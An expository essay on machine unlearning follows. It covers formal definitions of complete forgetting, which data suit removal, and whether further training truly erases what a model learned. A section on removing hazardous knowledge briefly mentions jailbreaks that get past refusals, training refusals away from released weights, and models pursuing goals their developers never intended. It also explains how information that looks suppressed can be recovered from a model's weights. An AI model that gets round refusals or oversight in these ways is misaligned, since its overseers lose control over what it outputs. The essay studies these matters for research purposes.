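# Complete forgetting as a design goal for learning algorithms

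## What does it mean for a model to forget something completely?

A machine learning model has completely forgotten some material when nothing inside it distinguishes it from a model that never trained on that material. Most research on retraining neural networks has instead tried, for decades, to prevent forgetting, because a network that learns a new task tends to get worse at old ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines harmful forgetting as a fall in test performance: how much worse a model does on earlier tasks at the end of training than it did just after learning them. It also lists cases in which forgetting is welcome, such as removing a user's private data. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller, 2024) draws much the same distinction between "selective" and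 "detrimental" forgetting. But a test score measures behaviour, and a model can fail a test while it still holds everything needed to pass, so someone who wants material permanently removed needs a stricter definition of forgetting.

### Weights, training and the forget set

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The training program runs some examples through the network, a loss function scores how wrong the outputs are, and an optimiser shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The program repeats this with the next examples, many thousands of times. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. After training, the weights are all that remains of the data in the model. They don't hold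 each fact in a separate place, so an engineer can't remove one person's address by erasing a single entry.

Fine-tuning continues training from a model's existing weights, typically on a smaller dataset. Retraining from scratch discards those weights and starts again from random ones.

When somebody demands the removal of certain training data, those data form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge removal against it because the forget set cannot have influenced it. Retraining satisfies any such demand trivially, as Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, but it is expensive, and so is finding the material to remove, such as every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. Machine unlearning procedures try to get the same result more cheaply.

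Under this standard, a model that has forgotten an example can still classify it correctly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, trained small image classifiers and then tried to remove 100 pictures belonging to one class. The reference models, retrained without those pictures, misclassified only 15.3% of them in a set of celebrity faces and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They got the others right because they had learned the class from the pictures that remained. An unlearned model that misclassified all the removed pictures would be odd, and its errors would reveal what somebody had tried to remove.

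### Silence, irrecoverability, indistinguishability

The claim that a model has forgotten something may mean any of three things. The weakest meaning is silence, where the model no longer outputs the material. A stronger one is irrecoverability, where nobody can get the material back by training the model further or inspecting its weights. The strongest is indistinguishability, where the unlearning procedure is as likely to produce any given set of weights as training without the material would be.

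Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, draw a similar distinction from an ethical perspective. They separate never knowing a thing (or forgetting it exactly) from forgetting it imperfectly, and both from knowing it but not acting on it, which they do not count as true forgetting. Their example of the last is GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which reproduced public code almost verbatim. The company responded with a filter that blocks exact matches, but the underlying model kept what it had learned. Stability AI went further with its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained from scratch on data with much of the explicit material removed. Aslam and colleagues add that people could have a legitimate complaint even if a filter worked perfectly. For example, a citizen may object to her government keeping a file on her movements, even if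 it promises never to open the file.

Current research uses the word "forget" broadly. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) considers a classifier that sorts pictures into broad groups such as "cat", and a user who wants it to forget a subgroup, such as Persian cats. The method, ERASE, changes the picture and leaves the classifier's weights alone. It first computes, for each subgroup, the average direction of pixel change that increases the classifier's error. When the classifier assigns a new picture to the affected group, ERASE adds a pattern built from these directions and runs the classifier again. One part of the pattern lowers accuracy on the target subgroup, and another part protects accuracy on neighbouring subgroups. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy on the target subgroup fell from about 90% to 28%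 with one type of network, while accuracy on everything else stayed near 89%. The effect was much weaker on recordings of brain activity, where accuracy on the target fell from 97% to 71%.

Chakrabarti and Baranwal call this "functional forgetting" and concede that the influence of the forget set may remain in the frozen weights, where an attacker could expose it. A plainer name is suppression, a change that keeps information out of a model's outputs but leaves it in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the added pattern and restore the 90% accuracy. Low accuracy may also be the wrong target, since a classifier that had never trained on Persian cats would probably still label many of them as cats.

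The paper's privacy test also has a problem. It uses a membership-inference attack, in which an outsider tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a given picture was in the training data. A score of 1 is perfect for the attacker, and 0.5 is no better than chance. ERASE lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.50 on one network, as one would hope, and to 0.37 on another. On the paper's scale, 0.37 counts as better still, but an attacker with that score could get 0.63 by reversing every verdict.

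Changing a model's weights can also suppress information without removing it. Golatkar and colleagues tried several ways of removing a whole class of faces that need little computation: they deleted the class's row from the network's last layer, trained the network to do badly on the class, or gave its pictures random labels. All three produced 90 to 100% error on the forgotten class, close to the retrained reference's 100%. But when the researchers trained each network on the forgotten pictures again, its performance recovered faster than that of a network that had never seen them. The comparison is essential because any network will learn the pictures if trained on them. Such a test can show that information is recoverable but can't establish that it is irrecoverable, since a model that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one.

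Indistinguishability removes the need to predict which attack will be used. Every attack, whether a prompt, a probe or further training, is a computation on the weights. If unlearning gives the same distribution of weights as retraining without the forgotten data, no computation can distinguish the two.

### The (ε, δ) definition

Requiring the unlearned weights to be numerically close to the retrained ones would be simpler, but close weights can still reveal that an example was in the training data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives a small counterexample. Take a linear model with one weight per input, and training data in which example *i* switches on only input *i*. With the usual penalty on large weights, weight *i* ends up non-zero if example *i* was in the data and exactly zero if it was not. Suppose an unlearning procedure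 shrinks that weight to 0.0001. The resulting model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell from the non-zero value that example *i* was in the data.

So the definition compares probabilities. Write D for the full training data and R for the retain set. A is the training procedure, which makes A(R) the retrained reference. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model A(D) and returns a new one, and may consult the data as it does so. Both procedures involve chance, so each gives a probability distribution over possible models. U achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

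P(U(A(D)) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(R) ∈ T) + δ

and

P(A(R) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(U(A(D)) ∈ T) + δ.

For any property a model could have, the probability that the unlearned model has it can be at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model has it, plus δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean strong unlearning. When both are zero, the two models have the same distribution and the unlearning is exact.

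The inequalities come from differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example changes the outcome of training very much. As Guo and colleagues observe, a model trained under that guarantee has nothing to unlearn, but most such models are significantly less accurate as a result.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still uses the same inequalities, but the comparison need not be with ordinary retraining. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows any "certifying algorithm" that has no access to the forget set. Papers quote the definition more often than they prove that a method meets it. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), proofs exist for convex models, whose loss has a single valley, and for other models under altered training or idealised conditions, while most of the field checks the definition by experiment. *Are we making progress in unlearning?*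 (2024) describes how the organisers of a 2023 competition did this by fixing δ at a small value and estimating ε for each entry.

What is such a guarantee worth? Take an 8-digit code, drawn at random, that appears in the forget set and nowhere else. A model that never trained on it produces it in a single guess with probability 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. Let ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which look like respectable values. After unlearning, the probability of a correct guess is at most

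e × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.03 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1.03 in a million. Nearly all of that is δ. The factor e alone would permit 2.7 times chance, and with δ included the guarantee permits about 100 times chance. Cutting ε to zero hardly helps, because the bound only drops to 1.01 in a million. To make δ harmless one has to push it well below 10⁻⁸, and for a 16-digit code well below 10⁻¹⁶.

A real procedure may do much better than the bound requires, but it may also do no better. For example, a procedure that retrains from scratch, but returns the original model unchanged once in a million runs, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The owner of a single secret might accept that risk, but a company that runs the procedure for a million separate deletion requests should expect about one total failure.

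We also can't determine ε or δ by inspecting a finished model, because the guarantee is a property of the procedure that produced it. Liu gives the example of points that lie on a perfect line, where removing one point and refitting produces the same line. Because the same weights can come from data with or without the point, the weights alone cannot prove that a deletion took place, even an exact one.

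*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that this definition, which protects against the most knowledgeable attacker possible, can be stricter than necessary even in toy settings, and proposes an alternative that accounts for the system's state after deletion. Guo and colleagues themselves acknowledge that weaker notions may satisfy a data owner just as well. That seems right for many ordinary deletion requests, but it is less persuasive for someone who wants nothing left, because the guarantee then has to hold against any future attacker.

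### Information in the weights

Golatkar and colleagues arrive at a related definition through information theory. They imagine an attacker who computes some readout function f of the weights w: an error rate, say, or the time needed to relearn the forget set. The defender applies a scrubbing function S to the weights first. Scrubbing is optimal for that readout if there is another function S₀, which does not depend on the forget set, such that

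KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | R) ) = 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The left-hand distribution is what the attacker gets from the scrubbed model. The right-hand one is what the same attacker would get from a model trained only on the retain set and then processed by S₀, so S₀ acts as a certificate of forgetting. S₀ must not depend on the forget set. If it could, it could discard its input and train a new model on all the data, and a scrubbing function that did nothing would pass.

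Computing a readout can never increase the divergence, so making the divergence between the weight distributions small protects against every readout. The divergence also caps the Shannon information that any readout can carry about the forget set. Both are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

However, the divergence is an average, so a small value can hide occasional full disclosure. An 8-digit code amounts to 18.4 nats, but a model with a residual divergence of only 1 nat could still produce the code about 7% of the time, if it otherwise behaves like the reference. Golatkar and colleagues got below 1 nat on a toy problem, but for their deep networks the computed upper bounds ran from roughly 3,000 nats to more than 450,000. These bounds are loose and the true divergence may be far smaller, but they don't rule out the survival of a short secret.

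Both definitions use probabilities, but a user downloads a single file of fixed numbers. Suppose the digits 73190482 appear in one of the weights and are also the secret code. Whether they are a trace of the code or a coincidence depends on how often training without the code would have put them there, which nobody can determine from the file alone. Shannon's measures apply to random variables, and a finished set of weights is not one, so somebody has to supply a distribution before the measures can be used.

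Golatkar and colleagues use the distribution of weights that training would produce across different random seeds. If training involves no randomness, this distribution shrinks to a point, and two models that differ only in the last decimal place have infinite divergence and are perfectly distinguishable. Adding noise to the weights fixes this. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, choose their distributions by hand, one before looking at the data and one after, and measure information as the divergence between them at the best trade-off with the loss. Intuitively, if perturbing a weight does not change the loss, the weight holds no information about the task. They liken the choice of distributions to the choice of a unit of measurement, so the question "how many bits about this code are in the weights?" has no answer until someone makes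 that choice. The perturbation test can also miss information that forgetting needs to remove. The leftover weight of 0.0001 in the linear model hardly affects the loss, but it still reveals the example.

### Depth and scope

The simplest scrubbing procedure that Golatkar and colleagues consider adds random noise to every weight. As the noise grows, the divergence goes to zero. They call this total forgetting, but the model is useless because the noise has destroyed everything else as well. "Completely" can therefore mean that nothing remains of one item, or that nothing remains of any earlier training.

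The (ε, δ) definition covers only how thoroughly a procedure removes the influence of the data in the forget set. If the code appears in two documents and the forget set contains only one of them, a perfect procedure will leave the code in place, since the retrained reference would have learned it from the other. One can at least search for copies of a random code. Liu's harder case is a fact such as who the president is, which appears in news articles, books and casual messages in so many wordings that nobody can draw up the forget set.

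Comparing runs from different starting weights tests the scope of forgetting. A training procedure has initialisation-independent forgetting if the distribution of its final weights is nearly the same whatever the starting weights were, including whether or not they held the code. Retraining from scratch trivially has this property because it ignores the old weights, and some forms of fine-tuning with added noise can approach it. Nobody needs to list the forget set in advance, because the procedure removes whatever the old weights held, including secrets nobody knew were there, unless the new training data put it back.

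A large drop in performance does not imply either kind of completeness. Catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of old abilities during new training, can be wide in scope and still shallow. Golatkar and colleagues point out that a network may lose a task while the data behind it remain accessible in the weights. Forgetting that is complete in scope also removes what was useful. The old weights then give the new model no head start, and it has to learn anything useful they held from the new data.

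## Which information should a model lose without trace?

Complete forgetting harms a model least when the lost material never helped it with anything else. Examples include encryption keys, passwords, randomly assigned account numbers, the random strings that testers plant in training data to see whether a model memorises them, and the lists of names with random birthdays that researchers have used to test unlearning.

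All of these are pseudorandom information, meaning that no efficient test can tell the content from fair coin flips and nobody can work it out from other knowledge. Some strings look random but fail the second condition. The digits of π pass standard tests of randomness, but a model that can calculate them can produce them again. Some websites use a public formula to scramble an email address into an identifier, which anyone with the address and the formula can recompute. Similarly, removing a key achieves little if the model still holds the short seed that a program used to generate it.

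### Why random strings are the cleanest target

A model can lose a random code without trace because the code is unrelated to anything else the model has learned. Losing it doesn't make other predictions worse, and the model can't infer it from what remains. Ordinary facts are connected to other facts, so a model that loses the fact that Paris is the capital of France will get worse at predicting text about French politics, and it may infer the fact again from what it still knows about ministries and embassies.

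A tester also knows how likely a model that never trained on the code would be to guess it, without having to train such a model. For an 8-digit code that the owner drew at random, the chance is 1 in 100 million on average, even if the model produces some codes, such as 12345678, more often than others. Golatkar and colleagues had to train reference models to get the equivalent figure for their photographs.

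The information content is also easy to calculate. A random choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so an 8-digit code carries 26.6 bits, a birthday about 8.5, and a 16-character password of random letters and digits about 95. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses biographies of invented people and counts about 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. The more bits an item carries, the stronger the evidence from a correct answer. A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 tries, so a tester needs many birthdays before a few correct answers are informative, whereas one correct 8-digit code is strong evidence that something remains.

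The claim that losing random content does no harm needs one qualification, because practice at memorising such content can teach a network something reusable. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. Partway through, they replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, but then rose much faster than it had at the start of training. The largest one-layer network, with 57 million weights, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation.

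By the end of training, a one-layer network had lost the original strings. To find where it had stored them, the researchers restored the old weights of its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and kept the new weights of its attention layer, which moves information between positions. Accuracy on the original strings rose above chance. The strings were therefore stored mainly in the feed-forward layers, while the attention layer had learned a general way of telling strings apart.

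A model loses nothing useful when it forgets one random string, but a model that had never trained on any random strings would memorise new ones more slowly. This matters for relearning tests, such as Golatkar and colleagues' retraining on the forgotten faces. If a model relearns a deleted string quickly, it may have kept a trace of that string or may just have had practice with others. A tester can separate the two by also timing how quickly the model learns a random string it has never seen.

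### How much random content fits in a model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. A trained model gives every sequence a probability p, and a standard compression method can use the model to shrink the sequence to about −log₂ p bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. If a model gives each correct token a probability of ½, the sequence shrinks to 64 bits and the model has memorised the other 640.

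The researchers trained each model on larger and larger datasets until the total saving stopped rising. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused.

As the previous section explained, Shannon's measures do not apply to a single finished file of weights. Morris and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty by measuring how far a particular model compresses a particular string. The method is good for measuring capacity but poor for proving removal, because it estimates the compression from the model's predictions. A model trained to give a secret a low probability would score zero on that secret even if its weights still contained it.

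Other set-ups give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found 2 bits per parameter for simple facts, such as a country and its capital. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, got about 0.785 with random labels and two-layer networks, and Nguyen and colleagues got between 0.5 and 1. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the best-known estimates at 2 to 4.

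*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much a small set of extra weights can memorize when trained on top of an existing language model. It reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per added weight on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In a smaller Qwen model, training on random sequences of 704 bits reduced the compressed size of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. A language model is trained to predict language, so at first it needs more bits to encode random text than using no model would. The extra weights had learned what random text is like in general. As with the practice effect above, the model keeps something from random data besides the strings themselves.

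Much of the spread probably comes from training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure drops from 2 bits to 1 if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 passes and searched extensively for good training settings. They found that the width a one-layer network needs to memorise N random facts grows only with the logarithm of N, for N up to 49,920, and they argue that earlier work underestimated capacity.

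Capacity is more limited than the count suggests, because the count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every name in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary in the experiments grows with the number of facts. A weight stored in 16 bits can also take only 65,536 values, so it can't hold more than 16 bits of random content, however good the training.

Even at a low estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. It could store about 500 million 8-digit codes, if the estimate applies to such codes and they appear often enough in training. Each code would take up the equivalent of 13 weights. The model can therefore store other information without losing a secret, and no overall score will show whether the secret is gone.

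### Records, inferences and skills

Laws and safety policies mostly concern less tidy material. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper by Bogen, Cooper and other computer scientists and lawyers, sorts this material by how directly it appears in the training data. Observed information is stated explicitly, such as "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information can be deduced from what is stated. If Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Concepts and skills, such as "Spiderman" or mathematical reasoning, appear least directly and draw on a great many documents. The paper acknowledges that the line between latent information and concepts is somewhat arbitrary, but deletion depends on a different distinction, which is whether somebody can identify the records involved.

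**Personal data.** Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, with exceptions for matters such as the public interest and some research. Machine learning researchers often assume that this right to erasure extends to models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still debated. The "right to be forgotten" has also sometimes meant only suppression. In a 2019 ruling they describe, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of its listings in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying information.

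Some personal data are nearly as well defined a target for forgetting as a random code. A ten-digit phone number carries at most 33 bits, or about 23 if the area code follows from the person's city. Other requests are harder to define. If a woman wants her photographs removed, it is unclear whether that includes family pictures or a stranger's snapshot with her in the background. Some personal information was never in a record. California's privacy regulators treat an inference about someone as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile of them, and a model may learn to make that inference entirely from data about other people.

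**Copyrighted text and images.** US copyright protects a particular paragraph or picture, but not the facts and ideas in it. A novel is therefore a record, though a long one with copies and quotations across the web. Models can store such records in detail. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial language models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book when prompted with the first few words of its opening chapter.

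But infringement depends on whether an output is "substantially similar" to the protected work, and there is no formula for deciding that. A model can also still draw a character after every protected picture has been deleted from its training data. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World. To prevent this by deletion, the developers would have to remove holiday photographs as well, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

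**Improperly obtained data.** Sometimes the complaint is about how a company got its data, regardless of what the data contain. A regulator may then demand that the company delete the data, or even the whole model, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. *AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for eliminating or reducing the effects of improperly used data on any part of a machine learning system. It applies the term to personal and proprietary data, as well as to toxic or badly labelled data, where the concern is the model's behaviour.

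When a company acquired data improperly, the forget set consists of the records that came from the improper source. The company may struggle to find them, since training datasets rarely include the origin of each example. The model may still keep any fact that it can learn or infer from lawfully obtained data. The company only has to give up what it gained from the improper copy, and comparing the model with the retrained reference measures that gain.

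**Hazardous knowledge.** A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, warned of models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the EU's AI Act mentions similar risks. Neither specifies what data to delete. A few hazardous items are individual records, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but most of the danger comes from combining harmless information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model to forget high-school chemistry.

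### Why deletion does not settle what a model can say

Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data, even perfectly, gives no guarantee about a model's outputs. One reason is that the model may be able to infer the removed information. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one man's records but keeps those of many similar people. If a user enters the man's address and a few other details and asks about his health, the model can combine those details with what it learned from the other records and may well answer correctly.

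Another reason is that users can supply the missing content themselves. If someone pastes a deleted document into the prompt, the model can reason about it as if it had never been deleted. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one step explained, which any chemistry textbook covers. The harm then depends on what the user knows and does, which editing the weights can't control. The paper suggests that many people who ask for unlearning really want suppression, and it advises policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

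The strength of this argument depends on the material. One of the paper's examples is a phone number that a model might still produce after every record of it is gone. The model could do this only by luck. With seven unknown digits, the chance is roughly 1 in 10 million per attempt, and nothing in the model would distinguish the correct number from a wrong one.

The argument is much stronger for ordinary prose, and Morris and colleagues have evidence for it. They prompted models with the first part of a passage and checked whether the models completed it word for word. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models completed passages they had trained on about as often as passages they had never seen. They did so by predicting ordinary language well, so removing any one passage from the training set would have made little difference.

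### The case for removing knowledge anyway

Some AI safety researchers want hazardous knowledge removed from a model's weights, mainly because suppressing it is unreliable. Users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the model's refusals, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Neither method will recover information that isn't in the weights.

They also think the argument from inference is weaker than it seems. Some facts come from long laboratory work, and a model can't derive them by reasoning alone. It could rediscover others, but only through a long chain of reasoning, and if it writes that reasoning out, a monitor can read it and step in. A user could paste in the missing document, but would have to obtain it first. Removal would also limit what a model could do if it came to pursue goals its developers never intended.

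A more ambitious goal is for a model to retain only what its intended use requires. Developers could list the abilities a product needs and have the model forget everything else. That list is easier to write than a list of every dangerous ability, which no developer can complete in advance because nobody has thought of some of them yet.

Even supporters of complete forgetting disagree about what a model should forget. An early proposal divided the targets into facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Others replied that much expertise is neither. GPT-4's ability to write code, for example, isn't just a list of facts, yet it seems possible to remove. Supporters now usually count skills as a separate target. One suggestion is to remove a skill by removing the facts it depends on, since a model that has lost the syntax of Python can't write Python.

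Critics also worried that a model with no understanding of manipulation could not detect when a user was manipulating it. And a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks that are individually harmless, whereas most unlearning research concerns the influence of particular records. One reply to this was that deleting the identifiable records still helps, because the model must then work out the rest by reasoning that a monitor may see. Researchers often test removal on fictional worlds such as Harry Potter's because these have few links to other knowledge. For the same reason, success on these tests is weak evidence that one could remove bioweapons expertise and keep the rest of biology.

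The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bogen and colleagues deny that deletion can guarantee safe outputs, while supporters of removal mainly want to make dangerous outputs harder to get. Whether removal is worth the effort depends on how much of the danger lies in facts that are hard to rediscover. That share will probably shrink as models get better at reasoning, and some supporters accept that removal would not constrain a vastly superhuman system.

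### Where complete forgetting is a well-defined aim

Complete forgetting always has a definite meaning once the forget set is specified. It is harder to tell whether forgetting that set would give people what they asked for. If they want the content itself gone, someone must be able to find every record that carries it, and the remaining data must not imply it.

Random strings meet both conditions if no copy or seed remains. Phone numbers and similar identifiers nearly meet them. The exact text of a book qualifies if the search also catches copies and long quotations, although a model may still complete some of its more predictable sentences. Improperly obtained data qualify for a different reason. The complaint is about the use of those records, so it doesn't matter if the model retains the same content from a lawful source.

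Complete forgetting is not a suitable goal for inferred health conditions, cartoon characters or the ability to design a toxin. A developer can pick a rule, such as "leave out all virology papers", and ask whether a model is indistinguishable from one trained under that rule. The question has an answer, but a slightly different rule would give a different reference model, and either model might still be able to do what the rule was meant to prevent. For material like this, it makes more sense to measure how much effort it takes to recover the ability.

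## Does further training erase what a model learned before?

Further training often stops a model from showing what it learned earlier, but it usually leaves traces in the weights. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) noted a widespread belief that neural networks inevitably forget old tasks as they learn new ones, and showed a way to avoid this forgetting. If new training erased everything learned before it, an engineer could achieve complete forgetting without a special method, by training the model on something else for long enough.

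### How new training overwrites old

A network uses the same weights for many different predictions. During fine-tuning, the loss function scores only the new examples, and the optimiser follows the gradient of that loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The optimiser will therefore change a weight to improve the new predictions even if doing so ruins the old ones. Weights that have no effect on the new predictions have a gradient of zero and stay where they were.

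A model with two weights can show both effects. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the old data are two examples, in which the input (1, 0) should give 3 and the input (0, 1) should give 7. Training on them gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 7. The new data are a single example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 5. The loss is (w₁ − 5)², so the gradient is 2(w₁ − 5) for the first weight and exactly 0 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the gap between w₁ and 5 by a fifth. The gap starts at 2 and is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100 steps, so the old value of w₁ is practically erased. But w₂ is still exactly 7 and would stay there however many steps followed. A tester who tried only the input (1, 1) would see the output change from 10 to 12 and might conclude that the model had lost its old training, even though half of it is intact.

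The surviving information can be spread across several weights. Suppose the new example were instead that the input (1, 1) should give 12. Training would raise both weights equally, to 4 and 8. The model now gets both old examples wrong, but the difference between its weights is still 4. Someone who knows only that the old numbers added up to 10 can't work out either number from that total, but training the model on it returns the weights to 3 and 7.

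Training a real network on new data changes its weights along many directions at once, so few directions stay exactly as they were. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and would gradually reduce w₂ too. But even a shrunken weight can reveal that the model was trained on a particular example, like the leftover 0.0001 in Guo and colleagues' linear model.

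How much a model forgets also depends on how much data it has already trained on relative to its size. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on Spanish while penalising any change in their predictions on text resembling their original training data. A model that had trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model with 6 million weights that had trained on about 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English with every improvement in Spanish. Without the penalty, a 2-million-weight model that learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits, completely lost its accuracy on the earlier ones. Larger models and lower fine-tuning learning rates both reduced forgetting.

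Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in outputs on old data, and they acknowledge that they used proxies for capacity and did not measure stored information. Still, their results suggest that filling a model with so much new material that nothing else fits would be a crude way to erase it. This would be a poor way to remove one secret, such as a short code, because the code takes up so little room that the new material would have to displace almost everything before anyone could be sure the code was gone.

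### Forgetting that reverses itself

The two-weight model suggests that test scores can exaggerate how much a network has lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They split the possible answers to each question (possible hometowns, for example) into two halves, then trained a transformer on biographies of invented people. People in group A had answers from one half, and people in group B had answers from the other. Once the transformer could recall all of these facts, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

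Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered as training continued, although the model never saw group A again, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot both old groups gradually, with no collapse and recovery.

The explanation starts from how similar the questions are. All facts about hometowns use the same few sentence templates, so the network's internal representations of the questions share a common component, whose strength Palit and colleagues call α. A training step on one new fact therefore also moves the internal state h of every old fact. To a good approximation,

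rate of change of h = −α × (average error gradient of the new facts).

Early in fine-tuning, training on each new fact shifts the network's outputs towards B's half of the answers. The outputs for the old facts shift the same way, so B's answers outrank A's. But because the old facts shift together, the differences between them remain. In a simplified version of the network, even at the lowest point of the collapse, the network still ranked the correct answer first among A's answers for most of A's facts.

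The old facts recover because of normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. When the shared shift grows, the part of the state that encodes each individual fact has to shrink. This does little harm while the model still gets the new facts wrong, but once it has learned them individually, the shift starts to obscure them. Training then reverses the shift, which brings back the old facts as a side effect.

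Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the model's output scores across A's facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which comes from small changes specific to each fact. They then fine-tuned a language model, OLMo 2 1B, while tracking ordinary facts it already knew. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when the new material was about invented people, but never recovered when it was about real products and their manufacturers. This is apparently because the kind of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it.

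Most of those facts were still in the model. The researchers recovered them by removing the single strongest direction from the total change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Finding the strongest direction requires the original weights, so someone with only the new weights could not use this method, and anyone with the originals could use those instead. But the result shows that a long and apparently permanent fall in recall can be mostly suppression. The slow decline is more likely to be real erasure, though Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model.

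### Do memorised strings fade?

Someone who wants a secret removed from a model cares more about whether the model still remembers that particular string than about how much it remembers on average. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) added unusual examples to the training data, then removed them and continued training on the rest. They counted an example as forgotten once a privacy attack on it succeeded no more often than a chosen rate, such as the rate expected by chance.

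In an image classifier, the attack stayed very precise for many epochs (passes through the data) after the model saw the planted pictures, and its precision took ten epochs to fall to about 65%. The measure used for speech and language models was "exposure", roughly the number of bits by which the model narrows down a secret string. In the speech model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps, which makes the string about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for unseen strings. In a language model with 110 million weights, exposure for strings of random tokens reached 2, then returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps.

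Repetition slowed forgetting considerably. Pictures that the classifier trained on ten times took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% precision, whereas pictures it trained on once were already below that after 200 steps. The model also forgot examples more slowly if it trained on them just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because the later updates were too small to change much of what it had learned.

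These attacks work from the model's outputs, and Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks can't prove that forgetting has happened. In another experiment, they gave the attacker the full training set and the exact order of the examples, so it could rerun training with and without the planted example and see which result matched the model. On a small classifier of clothing pictures, this attack was right 97% of the time about whether an example had been planted in epoch 5, even after 95 epochs. The example's effect was still in the weights, and the other attackers missed it because they didn't know the random order of the data.

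That is compatible with indistinguishability, which compares distributions over the random choices made in training. If the attacker doesn't know those choices, the two distributions can come closer. For the simple task of estimating an average, Jagielski and colleagues proved that the divergence between two runs with different first examples is at most proportional to 1/k after k further steps. This bound halves each time k doubles and never reaches zero.

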